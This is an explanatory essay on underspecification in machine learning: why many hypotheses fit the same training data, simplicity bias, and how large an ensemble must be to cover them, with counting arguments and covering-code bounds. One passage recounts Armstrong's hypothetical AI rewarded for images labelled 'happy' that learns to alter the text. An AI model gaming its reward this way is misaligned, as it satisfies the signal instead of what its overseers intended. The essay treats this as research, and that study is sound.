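# Can a small ensemble represent the exponentially many hypotheses that fit the same data?

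## Why several different models can fit the same data equally well

In supervised learning, a program receives labelled examples and searches for a rule that reproduces the labels. People then apply the rule to unlabelled inputs. The examples seldom determine a single rule. Several rules, sometimes an enormous number, give the same answers on every example but different answers elsewhere, and ordinary training returns one of them without any sign that the others exist. One remedy is to train several models to fit the data in different ways and compare their predictions. However, the number of fitting rules can grow exponentially with the number of useful clues in the data, while it is practical to train only a modest number of models.

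The problem also arises without neural networks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates it with a textbook epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average time D for which a patient stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, nearly everyone is still susceptible and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so case counts from that period determine only this difference. A fast-spreading disease with a short infectious period and a slower-spreading one with a long infectious period can therefore fit the counts equally well, yet their forecasts of the epidemic's peak can differ by orders of magnitude.

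### Four readings of one image

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same difficulty with collages of four greyscale tiles, each from a different public collection: a handwritten digit from MNIST, a photographed house number from SVHN, a piece of clothing from Fashion-MNIST and a vehicle from CIFAR-10. A collage labelled 0 contains a handwritten zero, a house-number zero, a pullover and a car. A collage labelled 1 contains a handwritten one, a house-number one, a coat and a truck. All 51,200 training collages follow this pattern, so someone studying them could not tell whether the task was to read digits or to sort vehicles.

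To find out which tile a trained model uses, Teney and colleagues also made four test sets of 10,240 collages. In each test set, one tile still matches the label, and the other three show either of their two classes at random. A model that has learned to recognise vehicles does well on the test set where the vehicle matches the label and scores about 50% (chance) on the others.

This example illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. A hypothesis is a rule that maps each input to a prediction or a score, such as "predict 1 if the vehicle is a truck". The consistent set contains all the hypotheses in a given class (such as everything a network of a certain size can compute) that fit the training data, exactly or within a small error. It is also called the Rashomon set, a term that Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) explain in much the same way in *Predicting is not Understanding*. The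 four tiles are redundant features. Each predicts the training label, so we cannot tell from the labels which one matters. A feature combination is a rule that turns several features into one prediction, for instance by taking a majority vote of the tiles. Many feature combinations also fit the training collages.

Target data are inputs from the situation in which people will use the model, usually without labels. The disagreement region consists of the inputs on which at least two hypotheses in the consistent set predict differently. With two classes per tile there are sixteen possible patterns of tiles. The training collages show two of them, and on each of the other fourteen some pair of single-tile rules disagrees. An ensemble, finally, is a finite collection of trained models, and each model in it is a member. (A member can also be one output head of a shared network.)

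Redundant features also occur in data that wasn't designed to contain them. Genetic variants often occur together so regularly that one can substitute for another. D'Amour and colleagues used this to build 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye, each using different variants from the same clusters. The predictors performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank. Their performance varied far more on participants whom the study classed as non-British, and a predictor's rank in one group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other (0.135).

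With redundant features, the right rule fits the training data as well as the wrong ones, so it is in the consistent set, but nothing in the data favours it. The failure is different when a misleading feature predicts the training labels better than the right features do. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought cancerous. If the ink carries some of the doctors' judgement that the photograph of the skin lacks, the most accurate model on the training data has to use the ink, and a rule based only on the skin drops out of the consistent set once the tolerance is tight.

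### Training tends to return the easiest reading

Training tends to return a rule that uses the easiest predictive feature and ignores harder features that are equally predictive, so the result is not a random choice among the rules that fit the data. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines how easy a feature is by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy available from that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if every positive example lies to the right of zero and every negative one to the left, but four if positives and negatives alternate in five bands.

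Shah and colleagues also tested a two-tile forerunner of the collages, with a handwritten zero joined to a car for one class and a handwritten one joined to a truck for the other. They trained four standard image networks on these pairs and then shuffled the vehicle halves among the test images. This hardly changed the networks' scores, but shuffling the digit halves instead left the scores unrelated to the label. The networks could learn the vehicles, as one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when only the vehicles distinguished the classes. In a synthetic version with one easy feature and 249 harder ones, all perfectly predictive, the trained network still used only the easy feature. This bias toward easy features can even reduce accuracy. When the easy feature was right only 95% of the time and the harder ones remained perfect, the networks' accuracy stayed at about 95%.

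The rules fit the data equally well, but the networks that have to learn them don't always. In the collage experiments, the small network classified 99.7% of new collages correctly from the handwritten digit but only about 69% from the vehicle, even when the vehicle was the only useful tile. Whether the vehicle rule belongs to the consistent set therefore depends on the class of models and on whether fit is measured on training images or new ones.

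Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of why the easy feature wins. They treat training as a search for the rule p that minimises

L(p) + N · E[D(p* ‖ p)],

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to write the rule down, N is the number of training examples, and the expectation is the average number of extra bits per example that one pays for using p in place of the true label probabilities p*. A long rule can beat a short one when N is large, provided it predicts better. In their tests on coloured digits, networks moved from simple features to complex ones in the order that the formula predicts. Applied to the collages, the formula has a discouraging consequence. Each single-tile rule, perfectly carried out, predicts every label, so the second term is zero for all four, and the shortest rule wins however large N becomes.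 More collages of the same kind would not help.

Simplicity bias does harm when the feature that is easiest to learn is the wrong one, but it is not a defect in general. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) recounts a large body of research attributing networks' ability to generalise to this bias.

The easiest way to get several models is to train the same network repeatedly with different random seeds, which set things like its starting weights and the order of its training examples. Teney and colleagues trained 32 networks this way on the collages and ran the whole experiment five times. Every network used the handwritten digit and stayed at chance on the other three test sets.

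An appendix by Shah and colleagues helps explain when changing the random seed makes a difference. On data whose features were all equally easy, separately trained networks came to rely on different features, and pooling ten of them improved accuracy by roughly 20%. On data with one easy but noisy feature, all the networks used that feature and made mistakes on the same examples, so a pool of ten did no better than a single network. Changing the seed can therefore change which of several equally easy features a network uses, but it is a poor way to get a network to use a harder one.

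In ordinary practice, many different models seem to fit the same data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the seed. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on the usual test images but 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. The researchers also trained copies of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. These copies did about equally well on the task, but the correlation between their associations of gender with occupation and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. D'Amour and colleagues describe reseeding as a conservative indicator that does not explore the consistent set exhaustively. That seems right. If reseeded models differ, the data have left something open, but the collages show that agreement between them proves little.

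The training algorithm also affects which features a network uses. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared plain gradient descent with Adam, the optimiser most practitioners use. They proved that, for a small network on synthetic data, gradient descent learns a straight boundary based on one feature, while a simplified form of Adam learns a bent boundary that uses both. Adam also did better on Shah and colleagues' two-tile images. But Adam doesn't always prevent reliance on a single feature, since the 32 collage networks that all relied on the handwritten digit were trained with it.

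### What people want several models for

Learning from disagreement among models that fit the same data is an older idea than deep learning. It belongs to active learning, the study of programs that choose which examples a person should label, and Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky analysed its statistical guarantees in 1992. It entered AI safety as "inductive ambiguity identification", a phrase from a 2014 agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists this first among eight problems. The problem is to build systems that detect when the training data leave the classification of a new input badly under-determined, and that then alert a person.

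Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with an old parable about an army network that learned to separate Soviet tanks from American ones. The Soviet tanks had all been photographed on sunny days and the American tanks on cloudy ones, so the network had learned to detect brightness. Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that would detect the absence of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and request information about them.

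One reason to keep several models is to notice ambiguous inputs. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) illustrates this with four positive and four negative points on a plane and four different boundaries, each of which separates them. When the boundaries disagree about a new point, the system asks a person for the label and discards the boundaries that got it wrong. "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning formalizes this as a game. For each input, the learner either states a probability, and loses if it is off by more than a set amount ε, or declares the input ambiguous and sees a label. For small finite sets of hypotheses and for low-dimensional linear ones, a learner can win with high probability while declaring only a limited number of inputs ambiguous. This guarantee assumes that the correct hypothesis is in the set from the start.

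A second reason to train a varied collection of models is to postpone choosing between readings until better information arrives. Teney and colleagues argue that more data of the same kind cannot show whether the digit or the vehicle is the intended feature, but that this information isn't needed during training. Someone can choose a model from the collection later, using a few labelled examples from the target data or an expert's knowledge of which part of the image should matter. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, tried something close to this on a real version of the tank story, using photographs of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. An ordinary classifier learned brightness. Their software produced a second classifier that also fitted the labels, and a person could tell which one detected tanks by looking at the two unlabelled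 images on which the classifiers disagreed most. This is a single demonstration, and the post does not describe the algorithm.

The remaining reason applies when nobody is available to ask and the decision cannot wait. A system can then choose an action that is acceptable under every hypothesis it holds. MIRI argues for this sort of caution using the example of a machine that serves sandwiches, where rejecting some good ones is a less serious mistake than serving a toxic one. An ensemble could apply this principle by accepting a sandwich only when every member accepts it.

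D'Amour and colleagues, who came to the subject from applied machine learning, described the same basic difficulty in 2020 as "underspecification". A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They put less weight on keeping several models in use, and mainly advise testing a model directly for the behaviour its users need and finding ways to steer training toward it. That works when people know what to test for. The safety proposals are meant for the harder case in which the designers don't know, as when they haven't thought of the cloudy day.

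These uses place different requirements on an ensemble. To flag an ambiguous input, it needs two members that disagree on that input. To allow a later choice, it needs a model close enough to the right reading. To support caution, it needs the reading under which the proposed action turns out worst. Although the collages have only four tiles, training one model per tile would miss some hypotheses, because majority votes and other feature combinations also fit the labels.

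Suppose more generally that every input has n yes/no features, and that all n equal the label on every training input. The collages are the case n = 4, with one feature per tile. How many models are enough when n is 40?

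## How fast the number of fitting hypotheses grows, and what that is taken to show

In the n-feature example, every feature matches the label in training, so a rule that uses only the features must, to fit the data, output yes when all of them are present and no when all are absent. The other 2^n − 2 patterns never occur in training, so the data don't constrain the rule's output on them.

### Four ways of counting

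The smallest count comes from assuming that one feature decides the label and that only its identity is unknown. There are then n fitting rules, one for each of the n features.

The label might instead require several features at once. A machine that serves sandwiches might have learned from approved sandwiches that shared forty features and rejected ones that had none of them. Its owner might care about any combination of the forty. Each non-empty subset of features gives a rule that approves a sandwich if it has every feature in the subset. With n features there are 2^n − 1 such rules, so each additional feature roughly doubles the number.

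A broader class contains every monotone rule, meaning one in which gaining a feature never turns a yes into a no. With three features, 18 monotone rules fit the data. Three use a single feature, four require two or three features together, and four accept any one of two or three features. One takes a majority vote. Three require a particular feature plus at least one of the others, and three accept either a particular feature alone or the other two together. The total number of monotone rules on n features is the Dedekind number for n. The number that fit the data is 2 less, because "always yes" and "always no" are monotone but don't fit.

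Finally, if we allow any rule, each unseen pattern can receive either answer, which gives 2^(2^n − 2) rules. The collages have fourteen unseen patterns, so there are 2^14, or 16,384, rules.

| Combinations allowed | Fitting rules | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature decides | n | 2 | 3 | 4 | 40 |
| All features in a chosen subset must be present | 2^n − 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | about 1.1 trillion |
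| Any monotone rule | Dedekind number − 2 | 4 | 18 | 166 | more than 2^(137 billion) |
| Any rule | 2^(2^n − 2) | 4 | 64 | 16,384 | about 2^(1.1 trillion) |

The monotone entry for forty features comes from counting the possible groups of twenty features, of which there are about 138 billion. Any collection of these groups defines a monotone rule that gives a yes when at least one group in the collection is completely present. Different collections define different rules, because the pattern that contains exactly one group's twenty features gets a yes only if that group is in the collection. There are therefore at least about 2 to the power of 138 billion monotone rules.

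The growth rate thus depends almost entirely on which combinations we allow. It can be slow even for a family that seems varied. For example, there are only n rules of the form "at least k of the n features are present", though they include the majority vote, the rule that requires every feature and the rule that requires at least one. The number becomes exponential when a rule can treat some features differently from others.

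The same sensitivity appears in neuro-symbolic models, which use a neural network to read concepts from an input, such as the digits in a picture, and then apply logical rules to those concepts to get a label. A model can give correct labels while misreading the concepts, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. The survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives an example with two bits, where the label records whether they differ. If the network can map any pair of bits to any pair, 16 of the 256 possible mappings always give the right label, and 15 of these are shortcuts. If the network has to read each bit separately, the only shortcut is to flip both bits.

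Counting shortcuts may be infeasible even with a precise description of the allowed combinations. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that counting the shortcuts that match network outputs one-to-one with concepts is as hard as counting the ways to satisfy an arbitrary logical formula. Computer scientists regard that problem as intractable in general.

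### The argument in four premises

Several recent papers take the size of the consistent set as a warning. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, write that shortcut solutions "can be exponentially many" and that fitting the labels as well as possible does not, in general, lead to the intended concepts. Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, build ensembles from models that each use a different subset of the features, and they call it intractable to enumerate all the subsets. An argument against small ensembles can be put together from such remarks:

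1. Real data holds many redundant features.
2. These features combine freely, so the number of fitting hypotheses is exponential in the number of features or larger.
3. The combinations make different predictions on inputs that matter.
4. An ensemble must represent each of these combinations.

If all four premises hold, an ensemble of a few models cannot represent the hypotheses that fit the data, and neither can an ensemble of a million. With forty features, and counting only the subset rules, a million models would include fewer than one in a million of those hypotheses. The arithmetic is correct, so any objection must be to a premise.

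### How many features an image holds

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the tank demonstration with Leask and Gorman, gives what may be the simplest evidence that redundant features are plentiful. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a dataset called double MNIST. Images in one class show a handwritten zero above another zero, and images in the other show a one above another one. People immediately see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but Armstrong points out that the images contain hundreds, because every piece of every digit, such as the upper left curve of the zero, can be used to tell the classes apart.

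The collage experiments support him. Teney and colleagues report that an ordinary network uses only a few pixels of the handwritten digit. When they trained many models that had to respond to different parts of the input, without further guidance, each model relied on one or a few pixels. Describing the collages as having four features therefore leaves out most of what a network can use.

Strokes and pixels are not perfectly redundant. Handwriting varies, so a classifier that looks at only one curve will make mistakes that a classifier using the whole digit avoids. A tight limit on training error therefore excludes the single-stroke rules, but it may still leave an enormous number of more complicated ones. A vote among a hundred imperfect strokes can be very accurate if their errors are not too closely related, and a vote among ninety of those strokes may be nearly as accurate. There are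 more than 10 trillion ways to choose which ten strokes to leave out.

So the first premise seems right, at least for images, but n depends on how finely one divides the input rather than on the dataset alone. Armstrong's next remark in the interview gives a reason to worry less about the hundreds of strokes. If the system later receives many unlabelled images of a zero above a one and a one above a zero, the useful features are the top digit and the bottom digit, as people thought. If it receives digits whose left and right halves come from different classes, it needs a finer division. Whether the strokes of one digit count as one feature or as dozens depends on which of them vary independently in the inputs the system will receive.

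### Which combinations deserve to be counted

Some of the 16,384 rules counted for the collages are very odd. For example, if "one" stands for the second class of each tile, one rule outputs yes whenever the handwritten digit is "one", except when the vehicle and clothing are also "one" and the house number isn't. This rule fits all the training collages. Yet it outputs yes when only the digit is "one", no when the vehicle and clothing are too, and yes again when all four tiles are, with no apparent reason for the changes.

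The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour "grue" to raise this problem in general form. Something is grue if people examined it before a certain date and it is green, or if they did not and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different expectations about emeralds first examined from that date on. A learner can make up similar rules for any data. "Use the vehicle until 2030 and the digit afterwards" fits the collages as well as "use the vehicle" does, and so does a version with any other future date.

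If the argument relied on rules with arbitrary dates and exceptions, it would imply that no finite ensemble could be adequate for any task. Such rules give infinitely many fitting hypotheses even when there is only one feature, so redundancy would be irrelevant. But people learn successfully from limited data, so in practice they must disregard most of these hypotheses. The argument therefore needs combinations that somebody could take seriously.

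Requiring monotone rules is one way to remove the flips. It eliminates 16,218 of the 16,384 rules for the collages, about 99%. But it does little to slow the growth, as the table shows, since forty features still allow more than 2^(137 billion) monotone rules. The argument doesn't depend on that number, however. The subset rules never flip without reason, and people often mean rules like these, which require certain conditions to all hold. Forty features still allow about 1.1 trillion of them. Grue-like cases therefore discredit the largest counts, but the remaining growth is still exponential, which is enough for the second premise.

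A simplicity prior discounts strange hypotheses more gradually. Before any data is considered, it gives less weight to hypotheses that take longer to write down. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies such a prior to an AI system's theories about the world. Each additional bit of length halves a theory's weight, so if two theories explain the data equally well, the shorter one gets exponentially more weight. Writing down an arbitrary rule on forty features means listing an answer for each of about 1.1 trillion patterns, which would take about 137 gigabytes. Such a rule would have negligible weight compared with one that names a single feature.

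The discount is less decisive for the subset rules because there are so many of them. Suppose we describe a subset rule by first giving the number of features it requires, with each number from 1 to 40 equally likely, and then saying which features. There are 40 rules that require one feature and about 138 billion that require twenty. Each one-feature rule therefore has about 3.4 billion times the weight of each twenty-feature rule, but the two groups have the same total weight. A prior can thus make every long hypothesis improbable while leaving it quite likely that one of them is right. To avoid this, the prior must also make larger numbers of required features less likely.

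Simplicity priors do help the case for small ensembles in one respect. The weights of all the hypotheses add up to one, so at most a hundred can each have 1% or more. Someone willing to ignore everything below 1% would never need more than a hundred members, whatever n is. But this helps only if the prior gives the correct hypothesis a reasonable weight. In the collages, a network can use the handwritten digit far more easily than the vehicle, but the designers might have meant it to use the vehicle. Description length also depends on the language used. Goodman noted that someone who grew up with "grue" as a basic word would have to define green in terms of grue and a date.

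*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives a different reason to worry less about complicated hypotheses. It treats models as points in a space where models with similar outputs are close together. If the set of accurate models is large, it may contain whole balls in this space. Each ball is likely to contain a simple model, such as a polynomial of lower degree, because simple classes of functions can often approximate complicated ones. A large set of consistent hypotheses would then tend to include simple ones with outputs similar to those of the complicated ones.

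That argument supports looking for a simple accurate model. It helps less with redundant features, because how similar two rules are depends on the inputs used to compare them. In the n-feature example, all the fitting rules give identical answers on the training inputs, so any one of them can replace the others there. To find out whether a simple rule can replace a complicated one on inputs where they might differ, we have to compare them on target data.

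Counting fitting hypotheses can mislead even when nobody has written down a strange rule. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) study the largest possible set of near-optimal models for N records, with no restriction on the models' form. They prove that, for large datasets and a small enough error allowance, the average model in this set has the maximum allowed error. Most members are about as inaccurate as the definition permits because there are more ways to make many errors than few. They also note that some of these models might be difficult or impossible to find with supervised learning. A typical member of the consistent set can therefore be very different from anything that training would produce or a person would propose.

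### Merging hypotheses that agree on the target data

The third premise is that the many combinations differ on inputs that matter. To test it, we can treat two hypotheses as the same if they never disagree on such inputs. Lee, Yao and Finn (2023), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, make this precise for their method, DivDis, which trains a network's output heads to disagree on unlabelled target data. They start with all the functions in a class whose error on the training distribution is at most ε. They then group together the functions that give the same output on every input in a set D of target inputs, and count each group as one hypothesis.

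With two classes and m target inputs, there are at most 2^m groups, because each group corresponds to a list of m yes-or-no answers. This limit holds even if the original function class is infinite. Dai and colleagues similarly define a model by its predictions on N records, so only 2^N distinct models are possible. They count two models with the same predictions as identical, even if the models use different features.

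For the n-feature example, the maximum number of groups can be much lower than 2^m, because a second target input with the same pattern of features adds no new groups. If the target data contain r different unseen patterns, there are at most 2^r groups. Lee and colleagues use the example of a classifier trained on cows on grass and camels on sand. If the only new pattern in the target data is a cow on sand, there are two groups, one for each answer, even if the animal and the background each consist of a hundred redundant details. If camels on grass also occur, there are four groups.

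The same reasoning applies to the hundreds of strokes in double MNIST. Suppose the target data adds images of a zero above a one and of a one above a zero. If we ignore variation in handwriting, every rule built from strokes, however elaborate, falls into one of at most four groups, because there are only two new patterns. Rules in the first group follow the top digit, and rules in the second follow the bottom digit. Rules in the third predict "one" only when both digits are ones, and rules in the fourth predict "one" when at least one digit is.

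Target data this orderly may be uncommon, and 2^m is still exponential in m. A hundred target images with a hundred different unseen patterns would allow up to about 10^30 groups. For some classes of hypotheses, a result called the Sauer–Shelah lemma gives a lower ceiling. It uses the class's VC dimension, v, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible list of yes-or-no answers. Straight-line boundaries in a plane have v = 3. Lines can divide the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no four points allow all sixteen. The lemma says that a class with VC dimension v can produce at most

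C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, v)

different lists of answers on m inputs, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of m. For a fixed v this grows like a power of m instead of exponentially. For straight lines and a hundred target points, it is 166,751, compared with 2^100, or about 10^30. The number of lines that also fit the training data is smaller still.

How much this helps depends on the class. There are only about 1.1 trillion subset rules on forty features, so for a large target set the original count is the lowest of the three upper bounds. Large neural networks, at the other extreme, can fit arbitrary labels on very large sets of images, so their VC dimension is high and the Sauer–Shelah bound may be no better than 2^m.

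Bortolotti and colleagues show how merging affects the numbers in one example. The task is to say whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. A model can do this perfectly by recognizing only whether each digit is odd or even, without learning to tell a 3 from a 7. They counted the shortcuts available to a model that learns both the digits and the rule for combining them, sometimes using an approximate counting program. They then merged shortcuts whose rules differed only on concepts the model never outputs.

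| Largest digit in the task | Shortcuts | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 384 | 12 |
| 4 | 111,000 | 127 |
| 5 | 116 million | 1,400 |
| 6 | 4.45 × 10^11 | 17,400 |
| 7 | 8.08 × 10^15 | 261,000 |
| 8 | 5.39 × 10^20 | 4.21 million |

Merging reduces the last number by a factor of about 10^14, so nearly all the apparent variety came from parts of the model that had no effect. But the merged count still grows more than tenfold with each additional digit. If the same happens with redundant features in practice, a large count before merging will greatly exaggerate the problem, but the merged count will still be too large to enumerate.

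The number of distinct hypotheses also depends on which outputs are compared. In the two-bit example, all sixteen mappings give the correct label on every possible input, so merging hypotheses that give the same labels would leave only one. Someone who wants to reuse the network's reading of the individual bits for a different task would still need to tell the mappings apart. Similarly, a driving model that confuses pedestrians with red lights can correctly decide to stop for both, and the confusion matters only when another decision depends on the difference.

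Merging by target data also has the weakness that the data are usually a sample. Suppose two hypotheses disagree on one in every thousand target inputs. On a random sample of a thousand, there is a 37% chance that they agree on every input and end up in the same group. This error would be tolerable for many purposes, but not if a mistake on those rare inputs would be disastrous.

The system's own actions can also change which inputs occur. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong imagines an AI system that is rewarded for images of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them, and learns from images of unsmiling people marked "sad". The face and the word always agree, so at first it doesn't matter which one earns the reward. The system then gains the ability to change the text, and images of unsmiling people marked "happy" begin to appear. The two hypotheses would have agreed on any target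 data collected before this. The third premise is therefore false for many of the combinations on any fixed target set, but it is harder to dismiss when the system can produce new kinds of input.

### Counting directions instead of rules

Researchers also try to use geometry to count the different ways a model can use an input. For a model that gives each image a score, the input gradient at an image lists how quickly the score rises as each pixel gets brighter. We can treat this list as a direction in a space with one dimension per pixel. If two models have gradients at right angles, a tiny change along one model's gradient leaves the other model's score almost unchanged.

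Teney and colleagues (2022) use this to define when two models are independent near an image. They add small random Gaussian noise to the pixels and ask whether the two scores vary independently. When the noise is very small, each score changes in proportion to the component of the noise along its own gradient. The correlation between the changes is then the cosine of the angle between the gradients, and their mutual information (how much knowing one change reduces uncertainty about the other) is −½ ln(1 − cos²), which is zero exactly when the gradients are orthogonal. This result applies to small changes around one image and does not imply that the models' predictions are statistically independent across a whole dataset.

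They then observe that the number of models satisfying the orthogonality constraint grows exponentially with the input dimension, but that many of these models are irrelevant in practice. Nearly all possible pixel grids look like static, and photographs occupy only a small part of the space, which researchers call the data manifold. Two models can have orthogonal gradients because they respond differently to changes that turn a photograph into something no camera would record. Such models pass a demanding geometrical test of difference but might still give the same prediction on every natural image, which is a direct objection to the third premise.

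The same paper gives the dimension of the manifold as the upper limit on how many models can be mutually independent while responding only to natural variation. This seems to conflict with the remark about exponential growth, because the limit grows only linearly with the dimension. In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can all be at exact right angles to each other. In a room, for example, the most is three. So if every pair of models must have exactly orthogonal, non-zero gradients at an image, there can be at most d models.

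The exponential claim makes sense if the gradients need only be nearly orthogonal. Suppose we call two directions nearly orthogonal when the cosine of the angle between them lies between −ε and ε. Two random directions in d dimensions fall outside this range with probability at most about 2·exp(−dε²/2). K random directions form about K²/2 pairs, so as long as K is below roughly exp(dε²/4), there must be some set of K directions in which every pair is nearly orthogonal. For a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, d is 10,000. With ε = 0.1, which allows angles within about six degrees of a right angle, there is room for more than 70 billion directions.

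This looser standard is the relevant one in practice because Teney and colleagues' training method adds a penalty proportional to the squared cosine, which discourages large cosines without forcing them to be exactly zero.

Allowing directions to be nearly rather than exactly orthogonal adds few directions when a space has few dimensions. Teney and colleagues estimated that the collages vary along about 24 dimensions. With the same six-degree allowance, a standard inequality limits the number of nearly orthogonal directions in 24 dimensions to 31. They also estimated about 12 dimensions for the features that a trained network extracts from Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used to study tumour detection. If these estimates are roughly right, the images in those datasets allow dozens of clearly different directions at most, compared with billions in the full space of pixels.

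The consistent set can still contain far more than a few dozen hypotheses. A count of orthogonal directions includes only separate features, while the exponential counts earlier in this section came from combining features. Forty features can correspond to forty orthogonal directions and still allow about 1.1 trillion subset rules. A combination usually can't be orthogonal to the features it uses. If a model adds up n orthogonal features with equal weights, the cosine between its gradient and that of each single-feature model is 1/√n. This is 0.5 for four features, an angle of 60 degrees, and about 0.16 for forty, an angle of 81 degrees. A strict search for orthogonal models would therefore exclude the equal-weight vote once it had found the individual features, even though the vote might be the rule that people wanted. The low dimension of natural data limits the number of features, which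 weakens the first premise, but it doesn't determine how those features combine.

### Whether an ensemble must represent every combination

The remaining premise is that an ensemble must represent each combination. Lee and colleagues give a reason to accept something like it. The training data give no reason to prefer one near-optimal function over another, so in their view our beliefs should cover the near-optimal set "as comprehensively as possible". They turn to target data because the size of the set makes this difficult. But spreading beliefs across a set is different from training a separate model for each member, so the premise needs a further argument to connect the two.

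Recent research differs widely on how many models an ensemble might need. Zuin and Veloso consider models that each use a random selection of four to ten features out of 100. They calculate that it takes about 60,000 models to have a 95% chance that at least one includes four particular features. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* reports that 5 to 10 members were enough in practice for bears, a method that trains ensemble members to learn different shortcuts and averages their readings of the concepts.

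The 60,000 models are meant to include one with access to a specified set of features. The 5 to 10 members only have to disagree about the concepts the labels leave uncertain, such as whether the model has seen a pedestrian or a red light, and agree about the rest.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) proposes sampling the set of near-optimal models by repeating the training procedure and keeping the models that are accurate enough. The average of their outputs then serves as a proxy for the full set. The paper also notes that two ensembles sampled this way can give different predictions for the same input, even when every model in both is near-optimal. A sampled ensemble can thus help estimate what the training procedure tends to produce but miss a hypothesis that the procedure rarely or never reaches.

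## What a small ensemble can cover and what it cannot

Whether an ensemble needs a member for every combination depends on what it means to represent, or cover, the whole set of hypotheses that fit the data. For the same million rules, one definition of coverage requires a million members and another requires two.

### Listing the rules or coming close to them

Under the most literal standard, an ensemble represents a hypothesis only if that hypothesis is one of its members. With n = 20 features there are 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 subset rules, so a small ensemble cannot represent them all in this sense. But few uses need a complete list, and a model close to the right rule may be enough for a later choice.

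Suppose a member is close enough if we can turn it into the right rule with at most r changes, each of which adds or removes one required feature. From any subset of twenty features, one change leads to 20 other subsets and two changes lead to 190. With r = 2, a member therefore covers at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 subsets, including its own. Covering all 1,048,575 subsets takes at least 4,970 members (1,048,575 / 211, rounded up). With r = 5, a member covers at most 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 + 15,504 = 21,700 subsets, and the lower bound falls to 49 members.

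| Changes allowed (r) | Subsets one member can stand in for | Members needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 21 | 49,933 |
| 2 | 211 | 4,970 |
| 3 | 1,351 | 777 |
| 4 | 6,196 | 170 |
| 5 | 21,700 | 49 |

Coding theorists call this the sphere-covering bound. A covering code is a collection of strings such that every possible string is within r changes of at least one member. The bound assumes that no string is within r changes of two members, which is usually impossible to arrange, so the true minimum can be higher. For r = 3, the table above gives 777, but Wolfgang Haas showed that at least 892 strings are needed, according to SZTAKI's online *Tables for Bounds on Covering Codes*.

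For long strings, the overlap need not be severe. *New upper bounds for binary linear covering codes* (Davydov, Marcugini and Pambianco, 2025) constructs codes for r = 2 whose size approaches about 1.32 times the bound. *Covering Codes With Improved Density* (Krivelevich, Sudakov and Vu) proves that the best codes are asymptotically at most a factor roughly proportional to r log r larger than the bound. So the simple division is a reasonable guide to the scale of the problem.

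Accepting approximations makes the ensemble much smaller, but its size can still grow exponentially with the number of features. For forty features and r = 2, the minimum is more than 1.3 billion members. If r is a quarter of the number of features, the minimum rises from 49 members for twenty features to 901 for forty. When r reaches half the number of features, two members are enough. With twenty features, one member can require any ten and the other the remaining ten. A subset's distances from these two members add up to twenty, so one of the distances is at most ten. However, this is hardly useful, since two random subsets also differ by ten features on average.

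Counting changes also treats all features as equally important. If the owner of the sandwich machine requires sandwiches to be non-toxic, a member that omits only this requirement is one change away from the right rule, but it would approve a toxic sandwich.

We could instead measure closeness by predictions on target data. Suppose the target inputs are uniformly random patterns of twenty features, and we accept a member that differs from the right rule on up to 10% of them. A rule that requires at least four features outputs yes on at most one input in sixteen, or 6.25%. The rule that requires all twenty almost always outputs no, so it differs from each of these rules on at most 6.25% of inputs and can represent more than a million of them. That leaves 1,350 rules that require one, two or three features, so 1,351 members are enough. For forty features, 10,701 members are enough to cover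 1.1 trillion rules.

This saving depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose every target input is missing exactly one of twenty features, chosen at random. A rule that requires four of the features accepts 80% of the time, while the rule that requires all twenty always rejects. The four-feature rule is therefore a very bad substitute for the twenty-feature rule on these inputs, though it was a good one on random patterns.

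### Estimating how the hypotheses are divided

Sometimes we don't need any particular hypothesis and only want to know what proportion of them predicts yes for an input. We can estimate this as in an opinion poll, by drawing k hypotheses at random and counting the yeses. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample proportion is off by t or more to

2 · exp(−2kt²).

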